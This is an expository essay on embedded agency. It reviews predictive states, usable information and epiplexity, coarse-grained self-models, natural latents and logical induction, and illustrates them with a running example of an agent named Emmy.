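An agent that acts needs causal states that take its actions into account. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study these states because they want to test AI agents in simulated worlds that take little computation to run but that an agent could not tell from the real one. Such a world only has to reproduce what they call the interface, the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. For a simple robot, it can leave out the planet's quantum dynamics.

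Rosas and colleagues treat two histories of actions and outcomes as equivalent if both give the same probabilities to later outcomes, whatever the agent does next. The groups of equivalent histories are the states of a machine called the ε-transducer. They prove that this machine is the smallest predictive model of an interface, where a model is predictive if its state contains no information about future outcomes beyond what the agent's history contains. They also show that ideal Bayesian beliefs about any accurate model of the world, however detailed, reduce to the same machine after merging beliefs that lead to the same predictions. An agent therefore can't justify distinctions finer than the machine's states from experience alone.

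A simulator can be much smaller than a predictor. To simulate Emmy's notes, a program needs only two states, the cat in the kitchen or the cat in the attic, and a way to add random mistakes. But Emmy sees only the notes. As more notes in a row agree, her confidence about tonight rises from 82 per cent to 88.1, 88.8 and 88.9, approaching a limit it never reaches. Each level of confidence gives a different prediction, so an exact predictor would need infinitely many states.

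Rosas and colleagues show that some models can be made even smaller if their internal steps may use negative numbers in place of probabilities. These models still produce ordinary probabilities as predictions, but they are hard to interpret because nobody can sample a history of hidden states from them. Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm for building the smallest model that doesn't use negative numbers.

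### Information that an agent cannot extract

All these measures assume that an agent can use whatever information it has, which can be badly wrong when its computing time is limited. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is a program that expands a short random seed into a long string of bits. A 128-bit seed has $2^{128}$ possible values, so a million-bit output that depends only on the seed has at most 128 bits of entropy. An agent with unlimited computing time could read the first few hundred bits, find the seed that produces them, and predict the rest.

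No physical agent could do this by trying every seed, because the search would take about eleven billion years even at a billion trillion seeds per second. Cryptographers call a generator secure if no feasible test can distinguish its output from coin tosses or, equivalently, if no feasible predictor can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. The output of a secure generator therefore looks like a million bits of entropy to any feasible reasoner. Modern cryptography assumes that secure generators exist, but nobody has proved it.

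Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that takes the agent's abilities into account. It starts from a set $\mathcal V$ of prediction rules that the agent can use. Each rule $f$ takes some evidence $x$ and returns a probability distribution for the unknown quantity $Y$. It can also return a distribution when there is no evidence, written $\varnothing$. The agent's uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that rules in $\mathcal V$ can achieve:

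$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{1}{f[x](y)}\right]$$

The predictive $\mathcal V$-information is the amount by which the evidence reduces this uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set it may be far less.

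For example, suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end and is on exactly when the switches are in different positions. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other. The two positions together give 1 bit of information about the lamp. But if each of the agent's rules can use only one switch's position, the usable information is zero. If someone compares the switches and writes "same" or "different" on a card that the agent can read, the usable information rises to 1 bit.

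The comparison adds no information in the ordinary sense, since no calculation on the evidence can increase its mutual information with the lamp. Xu and colleagues make the same point about encrypted messages. A message and its encrypted version carry the same information about the sender's plans for someone with unlimited computing power, but decryption makes that information usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to learning systems, noting that their internal representations can hold a great deal of information about a quantity in a form that a later stage of the system can't use.

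Unlike mutual information, $\mathcal V$-information depends on the direction of the prediction. A computer can quickly multiply two large primes, but nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product. The primes therefore carry much more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes.

$\mathcal V$-information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that the agent be free to ignore its evidence. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that evidence can still make a prediction worse in a single case. When Emmy gives 82 per cent to the room on her note, she scores 0.71 bits better than an even guess if the cat sleeps there, and 1.47 bits worse if it sleeps in the other room. Her average gain is the 0.320 bits in the table.

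### Epiplexity

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object that $\mathcal V$-information limits the time an agent spends applying a rule but not the time it spends finding one. Suppose a spy encrypts all his letters with the same key. Some fast program with that key written into it could decrypt every letter. If $\mathcal V$ contains every fast program, the letters count as usable even for a reader who doesn't know which program to choose.

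They also want to separate the structure in data from the randomness, because two sets of data can be equally hard to predict and yet contain very different amounts of learnable structure. For a time limit $T$, they look for the program that runs within the limit and gives the shortest total description of the data $X$:

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P}\left\{|P|+\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

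Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average surprise of the data under the program. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can extract. The average surprise under that program is the time-bounded entropy.

Finzi and colleagues prove that a secure generator's output has nearly as much time-bounded entropy as it has bits, while its epiplexity is almost constant. To an observer with limited computing time, a million-bit output is therefore about a million bits of noise with almost no structure to learn, even if it was generated from a 128-bit seed. Their theorem on structure is weaker, because it only guarantees slow growth. It assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and shows that some data then have epiplexity that grows at least as fast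 as the logarithm of their length.

Their definition doesn't fully solve the problem of the spy's key, because a program with the key written into it is short as well as fast. Their measurements come closer, because they include only programs produced by training a neural network and count the training towards the time limit. A simple estimate of epiplexity takes the network's surprise at each new piece of training data, subtracts what the surprise would be after training, and adds up the differences. This sum closely resembles the one that Bialek and colleagues equate with predictive information, except that the learner here has limited computing power. Finzi and colleagues describe the estimate as heuristic. It was typically several times larger than their more rigorous estimate, although the two usually ranked data in a similar order.

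They tested these measures on one-dimensional cellular automata, the family of rules that includes rule 90. They trained language models to predict the state of a random row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which behaves periodically, the models quickly learned to predict the result, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30, Wolfram's candidate for irreducibility, training made no progress, and the result looked like pure noise to the models. Under rule 54, the models improved slowly throughout training, and epiplexity was high.

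In another experiment with rule 54, some models wrote out the intermediate rows one by one, which requires only the short rule but a lot of computing. Others predicted the final row directly. On small budgets the direct models did better, probably because they learned which patterns travel along the row and what happens when these collide. Their epiplexity rose as their budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step models did better, and the epiplexity of the best model fell abruptly. An agent that is short of computing time may therefore need a larger model than a more powerful agent would, which is a problem if it is also short of memory.

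The order of the data also mattered. When Finzi and colleagues gave models the final position of a chess game before its moves, instead of after them, the models predicted the games less accurately but extracted more structure. They were later better at judging which player was ahead. But high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task. Structure made up a tiny part of the total information in all the ordinary data the researchers measured. In one collection of small images, the models could extract no structure from over 99 per cent of the information.

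### The big world hypothesis

Epiplexity concerns a given body of data. An agent in a much larger world keeps meeting new parts of it and may never find one model that fits them all. Javed and Sutton called this idea the big world hypothesis in 2024. As Lewandowski and colleagues describe it, an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution, so it should keep adjusting an approximate one. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) instead emphasizes that designers can't foresee how an agent's design will need to change.

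Lewandowski and colleagues' embedded agent is an automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states. They measure its ability to keep adapting by its interactivity over the next $T$ steps:

$$\mathbb I_T=K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

$K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$, and $K(x\mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ given $y$ as input. Past and future mean the agent's own past and future observations and actions. Like predictive information, interactivity measures how much the past helps describe the future, but it applies to a single history and needs no probabilities. Interactivity is almost zero for an agent that repeats one action forever, because its future is simple, and for an agent that acts at random, because its past doesn't help describe its future.

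The first theorem bounds the greatest interactivity an agent can achieve between some fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, up to constants. The proof is brief and has a doubtful step. It assumes that the agent's behaviour can't be much more complex than the agent, because the agent generates it. But the behaviour includes observations, which come from the environment.

The paper's second theorem uses a version of interactivity that an agent can estimate. This version compares the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy. According to the theorem, an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. This is nearly true by definition, since a predictor that stops learning makes the same errors as its frozen copy and scores zero. The theorem doesn't show that an agent with some other goal has to keep learning in a large world.

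In Lewandowski and colleagues' experiments, the agent observed only its own actions and had to choose actions that a predictor could follow only if it kept learning. Deep networks with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear design, failed to sustain interactivity, and their actions had no predictable structure. Deep linear networks sustained it by producing a slowly changing wave, and they did much better with more layers. The networks had at most four layers, and the researchers acknowledge that instability in the training method may partly explain why the nonlinear ones failed. Because the agent had no outside world to predict, the experiments test continual learning and provide only indirect evidence about agents in big worlds.

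### Estimating these quantities from inside

An outside observer who knows the true process can calculate all of these quantities, at least in principle. Emmy can't calculate them this way, because the calculations about the cat used its true chance of moving and the true error rate of her notes, and she knows neither. Her successive notes differ 24.4 per cent of the time, partly because the cat moves and partly because she makes mistakes. If she trusts her notes completely, she will conclude that the cat moves more often than it does, and say 75.6 per cent when she should say 82.

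She can do better by also comparing notes from two nights apart. Let $s$ be the chance that the cat moves, $e$ the chance that a note is wrong, and $a_k$ the share of notes $k$ nights apart that agree. Then

$$2a_k-1=(1-2e)^2(1-2s)^k$$

In the long run, she will find that $a_1=0.756$ and $a_2=0.705$, so the left-hand side is 0.512 for one night and 0.410 for two. Dividing 0.410 by 0.512 gives $1-2s=0.8$, so the cat moves with probability 0.1. The formula then gives an error rate of 0.1 for her notes, but 0.9 fits equally well, so she can't tell from her notes alone whether she is usually right or usually wrong. The method also assumes that there are only two rooms, that the rates stay constant and that her mistakes are independent. She needs extra memory for the tallies.

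Xu and colleagues prove that an agent can estimate usable information from examples, typically with an error that becomes ten times smaller when the agent has a hundred times as many examples. But the agent must see the true outcomes and be able to search $\mathcal V$ for the best rule. The estimate is also an average over many cases, so it doesn't determine what probability to give a single unproved statement. Interactivity is harder to estimate, and Lewandowski and colleagues note that calculating it exactly would require more computing resources than the automaton itself has.

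If an agent has never predicted a stream of bits better than chance, it can sensibly give the next bit a probability of 50 per cent. But it has no feasible way to tell whether the bits come from coin tosses or from a secure pseudorandom generator, because a generator is secure only if no feasible test can distinguish its output from coin tosses. More computing time would not help the agent predict coin tosses, but enough of it would reveal every later bit from the generator.

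## Coarse-grained self-models

An agent that can't predict every detail can choose to predict fewer. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), John Wentworth claims that most problems of embedded agency reduce to problems of abstraction. On this view, Emmy should model herself as she would model a gas or a city, using a few summary variables to answer the questions she faces.

### Maps and queries

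Wentworth uses "abstraction" to mean throwing away information about a system while keeping enough to predict some aspects of it. A physicist replaces the positions and speeds of gas particles with their number and average energy, and can still predict the pressure precisely. A chip designer treats 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts as the same logical zero, which works except in the rare cases when noise in the wires causes an error. A street map of New York leaves out potholes and water mains but still shows how far Times Square is from the Metropolitan Museum.

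A map is therefore good or bad only for a given class of questions, which Wentworth calls queries. He lists six problems that a theory of abstraction should solve:

1. Given the way somebody makes a map, work out which queries the map can answer.
2. Translate a query about the territory into a query about the map, and back again.
3. Given a territory, find the classes of queries that a much smaller map can answer.
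4. Given a territory and a class of queries, build the map that discards the most information and still answers them.
5. Given a map and the queries it answers, work out which territories it might represent.
6. Use several maps together consistently, as builders do when they consult a street map and a map of the water mains before digging.

Suppose Emmy's self-model records only how fast she works and how often she makes mistakes. She can use it to predict whether she will finish these accounts by six, but not which sum she will get wrong. To represent her limits, she also has to know which of these predictions her self-model supports. She may not be able to tell from the model alone, just as someone reading a map with no potholes marked can't tell whether the roads have none or the mapmaker left them out.

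Wentworth adds requirements for maps that include their user. The agent has to recognize itself on the map and work out what would happen if it acted differently. It can't ignore its internal structure, because its parts may have their own goals. The map also has to represent itself, and Wentworth suggests using a pointer, an entry that refers back to the map instead of containing a second copy.

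He presents all this as an explanation of his intuition and doesn't try to prove it. He would also begin with agents that make a single decision, while Demski would begin with agents that learn over time.

### When broad states predict themselves

For some processes there is an exact test of whether a coarse-graining loses anything. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Let $p(x,y)$ be the probability of moving from state $x$ to state $y$, and sort the states into groups. The chain is lumpable if, for any two groups $A$ and $B$ and any two states $x$ and $x'$ in $A$,

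$$\sum_{y\in B}p(x,y)=\sum_{y\in B}p(x',y)$$

In words, the chance of moving to any given group must be the same from every state in the current group. The groups then form a Markov chain of their own, and anyone who knows the current group can ignore the exact state when predicting the next group. The mathematicians Kemeny and Snell coined the term, according to *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012).

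Suppose Emmy's self-model has a broad state $A$, "working", and a broad state $B$, "on a break". State $A$ combines two detailed states, $a_1$ (working and rested) and $a_2$ (working and tired). If she has a 0.2 chance of taking a break in the next hour whether she is rested or tired, the broad model predicts her breaks as well as the detailed one.

Now suppose the chance is 0.2 when she is rested and 0.6 when she is tired. If $w$ is the probability that she is tired, she should forecast a break with probability

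$$0.2(1-w)+0.6w=0.2+0.4w$$

Her self-model doesn't contain $w$. If she starts half her mornings tired, the right forecast for the first hour is 40 per cent, but on any particular morning the chance is either 20 or 60 per cent.

Informational closure expresses the same idea in bits. Let $X_t$ be the detailed state at time $t$ and $Y_t$ the broad state. The broad states are informationally closed if

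$$I(Y_{t+1};X_t\mid Y_t)=0$$

so the details add no information about the next broad state once the present one is known. *Object oriented models vs. data analysis* (2015) describes this as having no flow of information from the lower level to the higher. When both of Emmy's chances are 0.2, the flow is zero. When they are 0.2 and 0.6, her uncertainty about the first hour is 0.971 bits if she knows only that she is working. It would average 0.846 bits if she also knew whether she was tired. Her self-model has therefore discarded 0.125 bits of useful information.

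For a single step of a Markov chain, lumpability and closure are equivalent, provided every detailed state has some chance of occurring. The two conditions can differ when the broad states have a longer memory. *Software in the natural world* (2024) gives an example in which the last two broad states contain all the predictive information in the broad history, but the details would still add at least 0.18 bits. *Emergence* (2025) summarizes another result from the same work, that informational closure is equivalent to being able to control a system through its broad variables alone, as a programmer controls a computer without tracking its electrons.

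Emmy can recover some of the lost information from her own history. Suppose she stays either rested or tired until her first break. If she is still working after an hour, she is more likely to be rested, so her forecast of a break in the second hour should fall from 40 to 33 per cent. If she works through the second hour too, her forecast for the third should fall to 28 per cent.

Good calibration can hide the missing detail. If Emmy forecasts 40 per cent for the first hour every morning, and half her mornings are tired ones, she is perfectly calibrated. Her average surprise is 0.971 bits, as she would expect from a 40 per cent forecast, and she cannot tell from her record of first hours that accounting for tiredness would lower it by 0.125 bits. If she is then tired every morning for a month, her average surprise rises to 1.088 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit she would get by guessing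 50 per cent.

The obvious remedy is to split "working" into two states, but this makes the model larger. *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries* (2018) examined this trade-off with a simulated infection spreading through random networks of ten nodes. Taking more of the network's local structure into account made the groups of states finer and the error smaller, but compression fell steeply. Fairly coarse groups were accurate enough for the researchers' purposes, which is encouraging, although the networks were very small.

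### Coarse-graining an unpredictable system

Even a process that nobody can shortcut in detail may have predictable broad states. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), looked for such states in all 256 elementary cellular automata, the family that includes rules 30 and 90. Their method had three steps:

1. Divide the row into blocks of $N$ cells and run the original rule for $N$ steps at a time.
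2. Choose a projection, which assigns a new symbol to each possible pattern of $N$ cells and gives at least two patterns the same symbol.
3. Check whether the symbols of a block and its two neighbours always determine the block's symbol $N$ steps later.

The check is the deterministic counterpart of lumpability. If it succeeds, the symbols follow a simpler automaton of their own, and anyone interested only in the symbols can run that automaton instead. If it fails, the search continues with another projection or block size.

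Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. One of the 240 is rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. They divided its row into blocks of three cells and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. These blocks follow rule 128, under which black regions shrink from their edges at a constant rate. Changing a few cells in the starting row of rule 146 can cause differences that spread without limit, but if every block keeps its starting color, the coarse-grained history stays the same.

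Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which a car moves forward whenever the next cell is empty. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the road into pairs of cells and recorded only whether each pair held zero, one or two cars. These counts were enough to predict how jams and empty stretches develop without following individual cars.

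The experiments show that a system can be computationally irreducible and still have aspects that are easy to predict, though some of those aspects are trivial. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row, and was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible. The one easily predictable coarse-graining they report for it works because the pattern 01010 can appear only in the starting row. They found a better example outside the elementary family, a 14-state automaton that can imitate every other cellular automaton. It has a four-state version that tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything else.

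Israeli and Goldenfeld failed to coarse-grain sixteen rules: 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. Rule 30 is also the one on which Finzi and colleagues' language models made no progress. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that with more computing power they could coarse-grain these rules too, because their numerical experiments suggest that almost every cellular automaton can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale. They couldn't prove this, and an agent might not care about anything visible at that scale.

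They also found that a single rule often allows several coarse-grainings. The observer chooses among them based on what she wants to know.

### The cost of finding an abstraction

Searching for a coarse-graining can take far more work than running the original system. A block of $N$ cells has $2^N$ patterns, so there are $2^{2^N}$ ways to assign each pattern one of two symbols. That makes 65,536 possible assignments for blocks of four cells and about $3.4\times10^{38}$ for blocks of seven.

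In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) avoided most of this search by building each projection one pattern at a time and abandoning it as soon as it broke a constraint. For blocks of four cells, this reduced the number of comparisons from 16.7 billion to about 80 million. A laptop could then search all blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new coarse-grainings between elementary rules, but none for the sixteen resistant ones.

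The number of comparisons Song and Grochow's search needed depended heavily on luck. For one pair of rules, it took 241,000 under one standard ordering, but only 60 when they happened to begin with a particular pattern. They leave open whether a reliably fast method exists. If the general problem is as hard as they think it may be, some brute-force search is probably unavoidable.

Emmy would have trouble even checking a self-model that somebody gave her. *Lumpings of Markov chains* describes a test for ordinary lumpability that takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of states. A memory of only 100 bits has $2^{100}$ states, so the test would take around $10^{60}$ steps. Unless the structure of her design allows a shortcut, she can only test her self-model on samples of her own behaviour.

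A commenter on Wentworth's post raises a similar worry about games with hidden information. The commenter recalls results, without giving a reference, that finding a nearly optimal abstraction of such a game is at least as hard as nearly solving the game. The commenter concludes that a theory of maps should require them to be easy enough to construct.

One reply is that an agent can use the same abstraction many times. If a map takes a thousand hours to make and saves one hour per journey, it makes up for that time after a thousand journeys. An agent can also use an abstraction that is far from optimal, or copy one from somebody else, as children do when they learn the word "tired" without studying physiology. But these savings depend on the thing being described staying roughly the same. An agent that keeps rewriting its own program might have to replace its self-model before the model had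 saved as much time as it took to build.

### Summaries that other models must contain

Since one system can have many coarse-grainings, Emmy needs some reason to prefer one over another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, identify summaries that any other good model of the same observations must also contain. A latent is a hidden variable that a model uses to explain what an agent observes. It is natural, for two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$, if it satisfies two conditions:

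- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent.
- **Redundancy:** the latent can be worked out from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

Suppose somebody packs each glove of a pair in its own box. The gloves are the same colour, but each has its own random scratches. The colour is a natural latent because opening either box reveals it and, once you know the colour, examining one glove gives you no further information about the other.

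Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the boxes but explain them with different latents, and each latent satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, anyone who knew Bob's latent could work out hers. This is because Bob's latent must account for everything the boxes have in common, including the colour.

They also prove the converse, that no other kind of latent guarantees this translation. Bob could use the entire contents of either the first box or the second as his latent, since either satisfies mediation. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if each box alone reveals it.

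Many pairs of observations have no natural latent, such as the rooms on two successive nights of the cat that changes rooms with probability 0.1. All four combinations of last night's room and tonight's room are possible, so only a constant can be determined with certainty from either room alone, and a constant doesn't explain why the rooms usually match. If Emmy uses last night's room as the latent, it satisfies mediation, but knowing tonight's room still leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the latent.

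The theorems also cover approximate natural latents, which are more common in practice. Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, noting which side comes up more often, and then flipping it another thousand times. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. Their theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

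The same reasoning supports one item in Emmy's self-model. If her memories fail independently and at a constant rate, two large batches of checked memories will give nearly the same estimate of that rate. Once the rate is known, one batch gives no further information about the other. Her error rate is therefore an approximate natural latent. If a neuroscientist's cell-by-cell model of her predicted the same batches and fully explained the connection between them, it would also contain her error rate, at least approximately.

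But the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, not that it can be computed quickly. Computing it could be as hard as breaking a code. Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that agents with little capacity tend to converge on natural latents, but they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem.

### Learning a self-model from experience

An agent may be able to learn a rough self-model without knowing its own design. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, considers an agent that is deciding whether to acquire more computing power. It can't simulate what it would do with the extra power, because the simulation would require the power it lacks. Hibbard's agent instead scores its past actions by what followed them. At time $t$, the score of the action taken at time $i$ is

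$$v_i=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}u_j$$

where $u_j$ is the utility at time $j$ and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later utility count for less. The fraction in front scales a short record up to the size of an endless one. The agent rounds the scores and adds them to its observations. It then looks for the program that best combines brevity with a good fit to everything it has observed, including the scores, and takes the action for which this program predicts the highest score.

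The program is a single model of the agent and its environment. If more computing power has led to better scores in the past, the program can capture that pattern without representing how the agent thinks. Hibbard's example is chess, where a program's search depth roughly predicts its rating. A designer can therefore estimate the strength of an improved chess program before building it, without predicting its moves.

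The scores can be misleading for actions whose benefits come late. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and an action brings no utility for two steps and then a utility of 1 at every later step. The true score is 8.1 out of a possible 10, but the recorded score is 0 after two steps and only about 3 after three. The agent also has no direct evidence about changes to itself unlike any it has tried. Hibbard acknowledges that the agent's model is only approximate, and that finding the best program takes resources that grow exponentially with the length of the history.

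### Agency and the predictive gap

When a self-model is imperfect, its predictions differ from what happens. Horibe and Suzuki use this difference to define agency in *Agency at the Interface* (2025). They begin with systems that do their own coarse-graining, turning their detailed states into broad variables that constrain the details. In bacteria, for instance, chemical signals summarize the surroundings and steer the cell's movement.

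Horibe and Suzuki distinguish two gaps. The internal gap is the difference between the broad state a system anticipates and the one that occurs. The external gap is the difference between how the system works and an observer's model of it. For example, the bacterium *E. coli* responds to rising temperature by suppressing genes for respiration, in anticipation of an oxygen shortage. When experimenters reversed the usual relation between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. An observer whose model treated the response as fixed would have missed the change.

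The internal gap is useful to Emmy in the month when she is always tired. She takes more breaks than she forecasts, so she can tell that "working" leaves out something important. But she can learn little from the gap on a single morning, because even a perfect forecast of 60 per cent is often followed by no break. In an ordinary month, her average gap looks as it should, even though she still loses 0.125 bits each morning.

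The proposal is less convincing as a definition of agency. Horibe and Suzuki classify seven kinds of system, from a rolling stone to a human being, by argument rather than by measuring their gaps. They accept that deep-learning systems do their own coarse-graining and have internal states that constrain what they do next, but deny them agency because outsiders specified their objectives. The classification therefore depends on a system's history, so two physically identical systems with identical prediction errors could be classified differently if one had evolved and somebody had designed the other. That may be a defensible view of agency, but it doesn't help an agent represent what it can't predict.

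### When models at different levels disagree

An agent with several coarse models has to decide which one to use. Demski and Garrabrant point out that limited computing power forces an embedded agent to rely mostly on its rougher models and switch to more accurate ones when necessary. Ordinary probability theory gives little guidance about when to switch. The models may also contradict one another, either because the rougher ones are only approximations, which is harmless, or because one of them is seriously wrong.

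Suppose Emmy's records show that she usually finishes a set of accounts in six hours. For her next set, a more detailed model with 300 entries at two minutes each predicts ten hours. The detailed model may be less accurate, because it may leave out the shortcuts she takes when entries repeat. But the earlier sets may have been shorter than this one. She can compare how well each model predicted earlier jobs and give more weight to the better one, as a Bayesian does with experts. That works only if she has enough similar jobs to compare.

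The disagreement can also affect what Emmy wants. Demski and Garrabrant discuss ontological crises, in which something an agent values turns out not to exist in its better model of the world. Emmy might want to preserve each of her memories and then discover that her brain doesn't store them as separate items.

Wentworth's programme covers these difficulties, since its problems include how to translate between maps and how to use several maps together. Natural latents solve part of the translation problem, but only for models that already make the same predictions about the relevant observations. When Emmy's models predict six hours and ten hours, the theorem doesn't apply.

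### Details that another agent can exploit

A detail that is safe to ignore in one environment may become important when another agent can see it. In the earlier case, Emmy has a 0.2 chance of taking a break whether she is rested or tired, so her broad model is lumpable and loses nothing. Then a new colleague notices when she is tired and invites her for coffee only on those mornings, which raises her chance of taking a break when tired to 0.6. Emmy hasn't changed, but her old self-model no longer works because lumpability depends on the whole process, which now includes the colleague.

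A less friendly colleague could make money from this. Suppose Emmy will buy or sell, for 40 pence, a ticket that pays a pound if she takes a break in the first hour. If she is tired on half her mornings, 40 pence is the ticket's average value. Her colleague buys a ticket whenever she looks tired, when it is worth 60 pence, and sells her one whenever she looks rested, when it is worth 20. Emmy loses an average of 20 pence a morning, even though her forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

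Wentworth considers a more hostile case, in which someone at the department of transportation reads an online traffic map and closes roads to make it wrong. He suggests that the mapmaker could randomize the map's predictions. Emmy's case is easier, because her colleague exploits a detail she could have recorded, and adding "tired" to her self-model would end the losses.

She can't add every detail that somebody might exploit, but she can watch for signs that she has left one out. Her colleague's offers are such a sign, since he wants to buy only when she is tired. If she treats each offer as evidence before she agrees to a price, she no longer loses money, even if she never finds out what he has noticed. Until she learns to read his offers, she could protect herself by stating a range, buying tickets only at 20 pence or less and selling them only at 60 pence or more. He then can't expect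 to profit from knowing whether she is tired.

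## Uncertainty about the results of one's own computations

Emmy's mistake was to leave a fact out of her self-model, so she can end her colleague's profits by adding "tired" to it. The diner from the restaurant has no missing fact to add, since every price is on the bill in front of her, but she still doesn't know whether the total is more than 100 pounds.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues propose a way to assign probabilities to the results of computations that haven't been finished. One example is whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which anyone could settle by calculating for long enough.

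### Why probability theory has no room for an unfinished sum

In probability theory, if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In standard logic, every statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that this digit is a 7. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. By the same reasoning, she must assign probability 1 to every mathematical truth and 0 to every mathematical falsehood.

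Standard probability theory requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows. An agent can have its own source code, as the recursion theorem shows, and its output follows logically from that code and its input. The agent would therefore have to be certain of its conclusion before reaching it.

The traditional defence of these rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Suppose the diner thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that her bill exceeds 100 pounds, and for 30 pence she sells a ticket that pays a pound if it does. If a friend who has already added up the bill and got 104 pounds buys the ticket, the diner is sure to lose 70 pence. But this shows only that her friend has done a sum that she hasn't, and to be safe from every such bet she would have to know all of mathematics.

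She might instead start with probabilities that respect only the logic she has worked out, and correct them as she proves more. Demski and Garrabrant explain why this fails. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can sort every sentence of arithmetic into true and false without contradicting the axioms. It follows that no program can calculate a probability for every sentence in full agreement with the rules of probability and the axioms of arithmetic. If a program could, it could also go through the sentences one by one, each time keeping either the sentence or its negation, so that everything kept so far has a joint probability above zero. One of the two always retains at least half of the remaining probability, so the program could find a suitable one by calculating precisely enough. It would then have sorted every sentence without contradiction, which Gödel's theorem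 rules out.

Any beliefs about arithmetic that an agent can compute contain an inconsistency. Realizability fails because none of the agent's computable hypotheses is right about all of arithmetic. Demski and Garrabrant report that if such an agent simply updates on each new proof, its beliefs swing wildly and never settle.

Suppose, for example, that Emmy gives equal probability to two hypotheses about the digits of π, that 40 per cent of them are even and that 60 per cent are, while the digits in fact behave like tosses of a fair coin. Each even digit multiplies the odds in favour of 60 per cent by 1.5, and each odd digit divides them by 1.5. She is therefore 98 per cent sure of the 60 per cent hypothesis whenever the even digits are ten ahead, and equally sure of the 40 per cent hypothesis whenever the odd digits are ten ahead. Both happen infinitely often in an endless run of coin tosses.

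### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues relax the Dutch-book standard. They accept that a reasoner will lose bets to people who know more mathematics, and require only that it not lose unlimited amounts to anyone who has to work quickly. They define this formally by treating the reasoner's probabilities as prices.

On day $n$ the reasoner gives each sentence $\phi$ a price $\mathbb P_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1. A share in $\phi$ is worth a dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75 per cent. Meanwhile, a slow "deductive process" produces a growing list of theorems. On day $n$ the list, $D_n$, might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

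A trader is a program that produces orders each day, such as "buy three shares of this sentence and sell two of that one". It must write its orders for day $n$ in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^3$. The orders may depend on past and present prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

To value a trader's holdings before anyone knows which sentences are true, the definition uses "worlds". A world labels every sentence true or false, and it remains plausible on day $n$ if it agrees with $D_n$ and with the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader $T$ exploits the market if the set of all plausible values of its holdings,

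$$\left\{\,W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i(\mathbb P)\Big)\ :\ n\ge 1,\ W\text{ plausible on day }n\right\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The trader's possible losses are then limited and its possible gains are not. A market is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind exploits it.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited amount before the theorem appears on the list, and gains 50 cents a day afterwards. The trader's total gains grow without limit, so the market is not a logical inductor.

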